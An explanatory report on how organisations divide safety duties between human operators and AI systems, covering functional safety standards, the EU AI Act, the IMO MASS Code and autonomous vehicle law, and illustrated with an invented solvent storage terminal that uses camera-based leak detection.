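# Dividing responsibility between operators and AI in safety-related systems, and setting operator competence

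## What has to be settled before an AI system is given a safety role

A safety-related system is one whose failure could injure or kill people, or one that people rely on to reduce that risk. Examples are railway signals, airbags, pacemakers and refinery emergency shutdown systems. For decades engineers built these systems from mechanical parts, relays and software that followed written instructions. Some now contain artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from example data. An organisation that wants to use such a system has to decide which tasks to give the AI, which to leave to people, and what those people must be able to do.

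In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, calls for a clear line of responsibility between the people who use a system and the actions of the AI. It describes two roles. A responsible person ensures that the organisation uses the system only in environments and contexts where it is known to operate correctly. An operator supervises the system while it runs, understands which situations to be alert to, and corrects anomalous behaviour before it affects safety. An anomaly here is any behaviour, output or condition that departs from what was validated and could affect safety. The operator may have only a minute to act, whereas the responsible person can take weeks over a decision and ask for more tests.

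IET says the basic competence rules for safety work still apply to AI, even though AI is now easy to obtain. Competence here means the demonstrated ability to do a defined task to a defined standard. The rules include understanding the technology's limits and being able to justify the safety argument. Few people can do both because, according to IET, safety engineers and AI specialists have rarely had experience of each other's field.

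IET covers each of the two duties in a single sentence and gives no method for carrying it out. It also warns that following its guidance alone may not be enough to comply with the law.

### An invented storage terminal

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A company stores a flammable solvent in eight tanks beside a river. Ships unload into the tanks through a pipeline. Fixed cameras cover the tanks, the pumps and the pipeline, and a machine-learning system analyses the video. When the system's score for "leak" passes a set threshold, an alarm sounds in the control room and the camera picture appears on a screen. One operator works there on each shift and also logs deliveries, checks tank levels and answers the radio. The system cannot close the pipeline's shutdown valve, so if the leak looks real, the operator presses a button that closes it and stops the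 flow.

The supplier trained the model on video from several other sites, most of it shot in dry weather. The company then tried the system out for some weeks in summer. The operations manager is the responsible person and decides whether, where and when the terminal may use the system. A technician cleans and realigns the cameras. A concrete wall around the tanks would hold spilled liquid.

### How functional safety works

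Safety engineers use a few everyday words in a narrow sense. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) takes its definitions from IEC 61508, the basic standard in the field. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. At the invented terminal, the solvent is a hazard even when nothing is leaking, and a leak is a hazardous event. A safeguard is anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as the valve or the wall. Good practice is to make the design inherently safe first, then add guards and protective devices, and only after that rely on information for users. Switching the terminal to a liquid that does not burn, if possible, would therefore be better than installing any camera.

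Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when something goes wrong. The safety function of such a system is to bring the equipment to a safe state or keep it there. At the terminal, the safety function is to detect a leak and stop the flow, and the safe state is a closed valve. This function depends on the camera, the model, the alarm, the operator and the valve, and the solvent keeps flowing if any one of them fails.

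IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the voting draft for a new edition of IEC 61508's first part, accepts that a person can form part of a safety-related system, so a company may count its operator as part of the protection. However, the draft does not consider the related human-factor requirements in detail and gives little guidance on how to check that the operator can do the job.

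Engineers state the reliability of a seldom-needed safeguard as its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. A value of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred demands, on average. IEC 61508 divides these values into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 runs from 0.1 down to 0.01, each further level is ten times stricter, and SIL 4 ends at 0.00001. IEC sets 0.00001 as the lower limit for any single system because it considers that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better.

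Such numbers are easier to defend for a valve than for software. Valves stick because of wear and corrosion, and maintenance records show how often. Software fails because someone made a mistake in the specification, design or code, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers call this a systematic failure. The IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. By convention, a developer who has met all the requirements of the standard may claim the target figure, so for software the figure rests largely on how people did the work.

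A safety case sets all this out. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting matters a good deal, so a safety case for the terminal's cameras would be poor if it left out river fog.

### Why learned behaviour changes the task

Machine learning weakens the convention just described. Nobody can write down what a leak looks like on video in every light and from every angle, so the developer collects examples, and a training process adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. ISO/IEC describes such functions as less specification-driven, with the data defining the behaviour. The developer then has no full written requirement to check the result against. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings resist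 analysis. Statistical testing could in theory replace them, but Ladkin reports that its use for safety-related software is controversial.

The nuclear industry has the same problem. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, finds that the missing specification and opaque decision-making together make hazard analysis very difficult. Testing can only partly make up for this. IET concludes that there is a gap between AI and accepted good practice, and that anyone who wants to use AI must close it with a different safety argument. This is why IET's competence requirements include the ability to justify the argument. The standard supplies much of the argument for an ordinary shutdown system, but somebody has to construct it for a learned one.

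The data also limit where the system can be trusted. ISO/IEC warns that if the training data miss important cases, the resulting model is incorrect. Even when the data include some rare cases, the many ordinary examples can bias the model away from extreme but critical conditions. Leaks are rare, and leaks in fog are rarer, so the terminal's system might do well all summer and then classify a cloud of solvent vapour as mist on a foggy night in November. Because no part has broken, no fault light would come on and the control-room screen would look normal.

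An AI system's outputs can also be unstable. In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors had detected her, but Ladkin recounts that the software's classification of her kept changing and resetting in the five seconds before the collision. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo automatic braking in favour of its own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before impact. The collision therefore followed both a software failure and a human decision about which safeguard to rely on.

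Some systems keep learning after installation, which makes them even harder to assure. Adelard points out that a developer would have to show that every possible later change in behaviour is safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases. The alternative is a pre-trained system, which stops learning before it goes into use. The invented terminal has one of these, so the model in operation is at least the one the company tested. The site can still change, however, and even a new floodlight or a repainted tank may affect the model's performance.

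All of this makes the operator's job harder. Adelard expects that operators may have to act as intelligent supervisors who can diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge, which demands much more than responding to an alarm. IET asks whether a person faced with unexpected behaviour can understand the situation and take control. It also notes that people who oversee a largely autonomous system get little practice at running it.

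AI may still be worth using. People make mistakes too, and IET sees a case for AI where a wrong decision does little harm, or where it detects serious threats that could not be detected before. The terminal's cameras fit the second case if small leaks at night were previously found only when someone walked past them. But a detector can also add risk. IET cautions that an AI system may increase the number of demands on other safety equipment. If a false alarm leads the operator to shut the valve during unloading, the closure puts a sudden load on the pipeline, and after enough false alarms the operator may stop believing them.

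### Four senses of "responsible"

People use the word "responsible" for at least four different things, and a company that assigns duties around an AI system needs to know which one it means.

Role responsibility is about whose job something is. At the invented terminal, answering a leak alarm at night is the night operator's job, whether or not an alarm ever sounds. Causal responsibility is about what caused an event, and objects can have it. If a cobweb across a camera lens hid a leak, the cobweb was partly responsible for the spill, though nobody would blame it. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame or credit. A manager who knows that the cameras do badly in fog, and keeps quiet to avoid delaying a ship, deserves blame even if nothing leaks that night. Legal responsibility is about who must answer under the law, for example by paying a fine or compensation. It can fall on the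 company even when no employee deserves blame.

IET's two duties are role responsibilities. Assigning them settles who should act, but not who caused an accident, who deserves blame for it or who will pay. Suppose the terminal's system misses a leak in fog and no alarm sounds. The night operator's role was to answer alarms, and there were none to answer. The model's error was one cause of the spill. If the manager knew about the fog, the manager deserves most of the blame, but a court might still look first to the company for payment.

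A job description that reads "the operator is responsible for safe operation" blurs the differences between role, blame and liability. It gives the operator a role, and whoever wrote it may hope that blame and liability will go with it. Whether they do depends largely on what the operator could see, how much time there was, and whether the operator had the authority to act, for example by closing a valve.

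### Where the standards stand

No finished standard covers giving an AI system a safety role. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid its use. The ISO/IEC report, TR 5469:2024, covers AI inside a safety function (the terminal's case), conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The report is purely informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

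A company should not rely much on that label, because Ladkin notes that courts and other outsiders treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done, whether or not the text is binding. Ladkin also doubts that the report's description of AI is general enough. The report treats an AI component as a store of knowledge that a conventional algorithm consults, which does not fit the adaptive flight controls that NASA tested, in which a neural network modified the commands that steered the aircraft.

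A successor that will set requirements, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is in preparation. Part 1 will contain these, for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. In 2024, the IET expected publication in 2026. The latest recorded stage for Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is a committee draft, on which comments closed on 11 April 2026.

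IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010, is also being revised. Voting on the third edition of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and the software part reached the same stage that day. Both are still listed as in development. *Standards Development*, an overview by The 61508 Association, an industry group, puts publication in early 2027. The new Part 1 will have more detailed requirements on people's competence. Its requirements on human factors cover only the hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance for the rest.

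The two projects depend on each other. The 2025 draft of Part 1 sorts AI software into technology classes. Class I is, roughly, software that developers can handle with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate set of methods yet. The IEC draft applies to class I as it stands and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. For class III, it covers only the hardware that runs the software. A neural network that checks video for leaks would probably belong to class II at best. If the final text keeps this arrangement, the terminal would need TS 22440, which is not yet finished.

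For now, anyone who uses AI for safety has to justify it. In the mailing-list post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that after an accident today people would ask why anyone took the risk of using AI. Kindermann adds that one day the awkward question may be why someone did not use it.

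Some engineers want only light regulation for safeguards that claim less than SIL 1, and IEC 61508 does not cover such a system if it can reduce the risk to a tolerable level on its own. Kindermann, who has seen people put some data into a system and celebrate when it performs well, would still ask them how they manage requirements, how they control configuration changes, and what solid proof they have that the concept works.

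## What the law fixes about who is responsible

The company at the invented terminal cannot divide the work however it likes, because laws already assign some duties to the supplier, some to the company and, in a few industries, some to a particular person. Legislators have tried three main arrangements. The European Union splits the duties between those who supply an AI system and those who use it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, keeps one human in charge of the ship. California and the United Kingdom make a company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. An employer's ordinary duty to keep people safe also applies under all three.

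The meaning of "operator" varies between legal texts. In the EU's AI Act it covers suppliers, importers and users, and in British law on chemical sites it means the company that runs the site. The IET uses it for the person who supervises the system.

### The European Union: supplier and user share the duties

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. It defines the provider as the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer as the body that uses the system under its own authority. At the terminal, the camera supplier is the provider and the storage company is the deployer. We assume for now that the terminal is in the EU and that its system is high-risk.

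The provider must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page in the online edition of the Act, lists their minimum contents. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may reduce that accuracy or endanger health and safety. They must also describe the human oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs and, when appropriate, the training and test data. For the terminal, good instructions would state that most of the training video came from dry days, and would either give the detection rate in fog or state that nobody has measured it. The responsible person can hardly decide where to allow the system without this information. But the provider only has to describe circumstances that are known or foreseeable, so the instructions may not cover a peculiarity of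 one site, such as low sun reflecting off the river.

The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Article 14(4): overseers must be able to | At the invented terminal |
| --- | --- |
| (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | The operator knows that fog weakens detection and can tell when a camera has frozen or moved |
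| (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output | The operator does not take a silent alarm as proof that nothing is leaking |
| (c) interpret the output correctly | The operator knows that a high "leak" score is a reason to look, and may not be the probability of a leak |
| (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The operator can dismiss an alarm that steam has set off |
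| (e) intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The operator can switch the system off, though this does nothing about a leak |

Items (d) and (e) suit a system that acts, such as a robot arm, but the terminal's system only monitors. Switching it off leaves the site with less protection and the valve still open. If the system misses a leak, there is no alarm to override. To catch that leak, the operator has to rely on items (a) and (b), which depend more on knowledge and attention than on any control the supplier can build in.

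In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that item (b) divides responsibility unevenly. They say the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. At the terminal, the context includes the radio and the delivery log, which compete for the operator's attention and which the supplier does not control.

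Compliance with Article 14 is also hard to inspect. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that the article requires a person who can actually override the system, and that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a customer can. An inspector sees only that the company gave someone the job and sent that person on a course. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the matter, considers this a poor proxy for the ability.

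The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deploying company to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are close to those IET describes, but the Act places the first on the company as a whole and does not require it to name a responsible person. A company could therefore have excellent instructions but nobody responsible for deciding whether to rely on the cameras in November. The Act also sets no test or minimum training for overseers, so the company must work out what "necessary competence" means for its own control room.

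The deployer must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. At the terminal, this duty falls largely on the camera technician. The company must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell affected workers about the system before it starts using it.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system in use. Suppose the manager learns that the cameras miss leaks in fog. If the instructions exclude fog, relying on the system in fog is already a breach. If the instructions allow it, the company has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk, so it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, the company must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor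 and the authorities.

Suspension makes sense for a machine that might hurt someone, but it is less obviously right for a safeguard. With the cameras off, small leaks at night could again go unnoticed. The company needs a substitute ready, such as extra patrols, but Article 26 does not require one.

A deployer can also become a provider, perhaps without noticing. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the terminal had bought security cameras with software for spotting intruders, and its engineers had retrained the software to spot leaks. If the new use were high-risk, the company would take on all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, which is the formal check against the Act's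 requirements.

The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since July 2026 the law has specified that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A supplier does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers have an incentive to put this restriction in their terms, so a company that plans to adapt a product should check for it before buying.

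The two roles also fit a simple sale better than most AI projects. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that AI value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. For the terminal's system, one firm might make the base model, a second might train it on leaks, and a third might install the cameras and choose the alarm threshold. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, with an exception for most free and open-source components. The company running the terminal still has to find out which of the three firms knows how fog affects the system.

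### What the EU changed in 2026, and which systems it covers

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

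The high-risk rules may not apply to older systems. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, the rules do not apply to that model, or to identical units sold later, unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that buys an established leak detector in 2029 may therefore have no right under the Act to Article 13 instructions, in which case it would have to ask for them in the contract.

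The AI literacy duty in Article 4 is already in force, and it also covers AI systems that are not high-risk. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to make informed decisions about AI. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Under the new wording they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. EU legislators explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The new duty is too weak to rely on for safety work, because a company might satisfy it and still have a night operator who cannot interpret the alarm screen. The competence requirement in Article 26 is unchanged, but it covers only high-risk systems.

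Much therefore depends on whether a system is classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to that classification. In the first, the AI is a safety component of a product covered by the Annex I laws, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. In the second, the AI's use is listed in Annex III, where the entry for critical infrastructure also depends on whether the AI is a "safety component".

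The Omnibus narrowed that term. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception limits the effect of the change. The new definition gives weight to how the provider describes the product, because the provider determines the intended purpose through the instructions, sales material and technical documents, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *EU AI Act News* (2026).

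The European Commission's draft guidelines do not make clear whether a leak detector is high-risk. They count detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as a safety function, and they count false negatives, which here means missed leaks, as failures. But the draft examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* point in both directions. A patrol robot in a heating plant is not high-risk, because it can only detect and cannot intervene. A system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk, although it too seems only to detect. For electricity grids, the Commission classifies anomaly detection that supports decisions about shutdown differently from anomaly detection that a human operator then checks. It is hard to find a principle that separates these cases, and a company with a similar system should not treat the drafts as settled.

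The terminal may also fall outside the rules because storing solvent is not in a sector that the critical infrastructure entry covers. Those sectors are digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The law firm SRD notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that systems outside them are not high-risk under that entry. The terminal's system would then be high-risk only by the product route, for instance as a safety component of equipment for explosive atmospheres that needs third-party assessment. The supplier and the company might therefore have no duties under Articles 13, 14 and 26, even though a fire in a tank farm could kill people.

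The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's main regime by moving the EU's Machinery Regulation to the part of Annex I that already contained cars, aircraft and trains. Most of the Act does not apply directly to these products, and the law for each sector has to adopt equivalent requirements. For machinery, the Commission must add health and safety requirements on high-risk AI that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Articles 13 and 14, among others, but need not reflect Article 26. A factory robot will therefore need proper instructions and a means of oversight, but the duty to assign a competent person to oversee it will have to come from other law, mainly workplace safety law.

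### Ships: one human stays in charge

A ship's master, or captain, is responsible for the ship, and the IMO kept this rule in its safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships, the MASS Code. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

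According to Leite Neves da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, a ship's master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment, and the incoming master must have enough time and information to understand the situation before taking over. The main strength of this arrangement is that if a ship runs aground, investigators should be able to establish at once who was in command.

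Leite Neves da Luz argues that naming a responsible person does not make the responsibility real, and sees the main danger as a "capability gap", in which a person has the responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to carry it out. The master must understand enough to judge whether an output is reliable in the present conditions, but need not be able to reconstruct every step of the computation. The master also needs time to act, which a slow data link or a badly designed screen can use up. The Code therefore provides for an override that is simple, immediately available and independent of the system it controls. Lines of authority must also be clear, which is harder when one centre looks after several ships. The ship's systems should keep data for at least 30 days so that investigators can find out whether the master had a realistic chance to intervene.

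International law requires a ship's master to help people in danger at sea, but naming a master does not ensure that the ship is equipped for rescue. A master ashore can order a ship without crew to turn towards a sinking boat. However competent that master is, the rescue cannot be completed unless someone has installed equipment that can lift survivors from the water. The Code requires plans for rescue, including equipment that works without a crew.

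Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, raises a more basic objection to an advanced draft of the code. The draft defines autonomous ships as ones whose systems run without human assistance, yet it also requires human oversight and control. It acknowledges the contradiction without resolving it, and Friedman doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The objection is partly about wording, since a ship can steer itself for hours while somebody stands ready to intervene. But it also matters for staffing, because if a master must always be able to step in, the shipowner has to pay for enough attentive people ashore, which reduces the expected saving.

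The Code is voluntary, so its effect depends on how each flag state (the country where a ship is registered) uses it when approving ships, and it does not decide civil or criminal liability. Leite Neves da Luz suggests that trials should cover failed overrides and alerts from several ships at once, because counting voyages without accidents would reveal little about whether a master can take control.

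### Road vehicles: a company takes the driver's place

A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, police may issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer when its vehicle commits a moving violation (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV can also restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions.

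These graded powers fill a gap that a 2023 case exposed. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how cars from the company Cruise blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. At the time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated with Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Under the new powers, it could have ordered that cut itself. That October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew the permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging.

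Holding the company responsible puts pressure on the party that can change the software, whereas fining a passenger would not improve the next trip. But the California notice is weak on its own. The Assembly paper points out that it carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver pays a fine and can eventually lose the licence. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. Police need not send the DMV a copy, so the regulator depends partly on the company to report itself, and the paper finds no clear way for police to check that it has done so.

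A company that takes over the driver's responsibility also needs staff whom others can reach. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and sets qualifications for the staff who drive or advise vehicles remotely.

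Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility among three parties. The authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for the vehicle's continuing ability to drive itself safely and legally. If a journey needs someone in the vehicle who could take over, that person is the user-in-charge. While the vehicle drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the vehicle issues a "transition demand", a request to take back control, the user-in-charge has a set period to respond before this protection ends. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a company acting as the licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.

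The British Act deals with several of the weaknesses in California's approach. Regulators will be able to fine the companies and order them to put things right. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, for which senior managers may also be liable. Ministers must write the Act's safety principles so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The hardest case for the Act is probably the handover, when a user-in-charge who has been reading for an hour may become the legal driver again within seconds. Whether that is fair depends on how much warning the vehicle gives.

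The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, and brought forward pilots of taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver to spring 2026.

### What employers owe in any case

A leak detector in a British storage terminal falls under none of these three schemes, but the company that runs the site still has extensive duties, most of which long predate machine learning. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must protect its employees so far as is reasonably practicable, which includes giving them information, instruction, training and supervision. It owes a similar duty to other people whom its work may endanger, such as the ship's crew and the neighbours. Since a Court of Appeal judgment of 1949, "reasonably practicable"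 has meant that employers must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

Employers must also assess risks, appoint competent people to help them with safety, and consider what employees are capable of before giving them tasks. If the terminal holds 5,000 tonnes or more of a typical flammable liquid, it will normally also fall under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015. The company must then take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. Its safety management system must set out the roles, responsibilities and training of the people who manage major hazards. British law therefore does require such a company to write down who does what, which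 the EU's Article 26 does not.

The operator must also take reasonable care, and a supplier of equipment for use at work must make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable and provide adequate information about its use. If the company commits an offence through a manager's consent, connivance or neglect, the courts can convict that manager too. A terminal manager who kept quiet about the fog could therefore face prosecution personally.

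These general duties cover the terminal even though a gap in the AI Act leaves it out. They apply whether or not a system is "high-risk", or even AI. If the company switches off its cameras, it still has to control the risk of a leak by some other means. The weakness is that the law sets a goal and leaves the employer to work out what meets it. Employers can draw on decades of accepted good practice for pressure vessels, but there is little for leak detectors that use machine learning, so the company may find out what was reasonably practicable only when a court decides after an accident.

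### Who pays after an accident

Rules about roles and offences do not determine who compensates the injured. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims obtain evidence and prove that someone's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports no successor. The remaining EU-level measure is a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It gives claimants access to evidence and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

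That directive helps victims claim against the manufacturer of a defective product. It does much less for someone injured because the terminal placed its cameras badly or left an untrained operator alone with the alarms. Such a claim rests on national law about fault, which differs between countries, and the victim may have to show what a better-trained operator would have noticed. Leak detectors have no equivalent of the simpler British rule for self-driving vehicles. Under an act of 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever is liable.

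Until the high-risk rules apply, Bauer expects contracts to determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does. The terminal's supply contract could require test results for fog and advance notice of any change to the model, and could set what the supplier must pay if the results prove false. The company would still have its own duties to its workers and neighbours.

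## Dividing tasks, authority and accountability

The law leaves most of the detailed division of work to the company. For example, no statute specifies who should watch the pipeline at the invented terminal when fog hides it from the cameras. The company can settle such questions in an allocation table that lists every safety task and who does each part of it.

### Building the table

The first step is to list the tasks in each mode of operation. Most sites need five modes: normal running, degraded running (when something works less well than usual), emergency, maintenance, and the period after an update. Some tasks exist in only one mode. For example, after a technician takes a camera down for cleaning, somebody has to confirm that it works and points the right way. A table that covered only normal running would omit this task.

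For each task, the company then records who or what senses the situation, who or what decides, who or what acts, and who can override the decision. It also records which person or organisation answers for the result. Naming a post, such as "night operator", helps because an entry like "operations" lets several people assume that somebody else has the job.

An AI system can appear in any column except the last. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) explains that an AI system cannot be liable, because it is not a legal person, or morally responsible, because it does not count as a moral agent. It can be given a task and can be one of the causes of an accident. Some researchers want to program AI systems to be responsible, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

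Many companies already have a RACI matrix, a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each piece of work. A later white paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, finds these charts inadequate for such systems because they assign large tasks, such as "prepare the safety case", and cannot represent a machine-learning supply chain in which dozens of people affect what the operator sees.

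### How much the AI may do alone

Engineers often describe the human part in a decision as "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot go ahead until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. The difference matters most when an inattentive person does nothing, because the action then goes ahead only if the human is on the loop.

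"Human in command" has no settled meaning. Adelard uses it for the strictest arrangement, in which the AI acts only on request and only on specified tasks. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses it for an arrangement in which a person sets goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works within them. That person might be off duty when the system acts. A company that uses the phrase should therefore state in writing which meaning it intends.

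The case for giving the AI more freedom is stronger when decisions must be made quickly. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of electricity grids, where balancing the load can take milliseconds and any person would be too slow. They accept full automation there if the design and its safeguards ensure safety. They suggest a human on the loop for steady operation and predictive maintenance, and a human in the loop for decisions whose errors could cause major harm.

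Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear sites. It would reserve its strict form of human in command for more critical uses or for the first months of a new system. It also warns that a human in the loop may not suit systems that must decide quickly or handle large volumes of data.

Tasks that are both fast and critical are hard to assign, because a person is too slow to approve each action and an error could kill someone. A supervisor who cannot react in time does not help. The company can limit what the AI may do, or give the fast action to a conventional device whose behaviour engineers can specify, such as a pressure switch that trips a pump. Adelard expects that AI will not be an option for some highly critical functions.

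A company should choose the mode for each task separately, because one system can combine several. At the terminal, the operator is in the loop for closing the valve, but no human approves the model's output when it gives no alert. Calling the whole system "human in the loop" would hide its most dangerous failure, which is the model giving no alert when one is needed.

### Modelling who is responsible for what

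A complete table can still contain errors, and the role-responsibility modelling of Ryan and colleagues is a way to look for them. Its basic unit is the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where an actor is a person, an institution or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The sentence must also specify whether the responsibility is role, causal, moral or legal.

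The analysts first list the people, institutions and AI systems involved in operation, and the information and equipment they use. They then work backwards to the people who developed, supplied or regulated those things. Next they draw the first diagram, which shows how the plan connects everyone to their tasks and to each other, for instance who uses whose output and who is subordinate to whom.

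A second diagram shows how the plan could fail. The analysts apply seven guidewords to each task, a technique borrowed from chemical engineers' hazard studies. The examples in this table come from the invented terminal.

| Guideword | What it might uncover at the terminal |
| --- | --- |
| Insufficient or partial | The technician cleans only the cameras within easy reach |
| Misassigned | The night operator has to judge whether a new model version is safe |
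| Overloaded | An alarm sounds while the operator is on the radio and logging a delivery |
| Duplicated or conflicting | The supplier and the technician both adjust the alarm threshold |
| Missing | Nobody tells the night shift that a camera is off |
| Early, late or out of order | Unloading starts before the technician has realigned a camera |
| Incorrect | The installer sets the threshold too high |

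Ryan and colleagues tried the method on the 2018 Uber collision in Tempe. In their first diagram, the driving system has to warn of a collision, and the safety driver has to watch the road and intervene. Uber has to analyse the risks and check that its drivers stay attentive. In the second, the warning becomes "late", and the risk analysis and the driver's monitoring become "insufficient".

They also set out eight findings about the accident, with the legal outcome of each. Four concern Uber, which did little to monitor the driver's attention, did little risk analysis, deactivated an automatic braking system and lacked a safety culture. All four contributed to the death, and no court tested Uber's liability for any of them. Prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and Uber settled the family's civil claim. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

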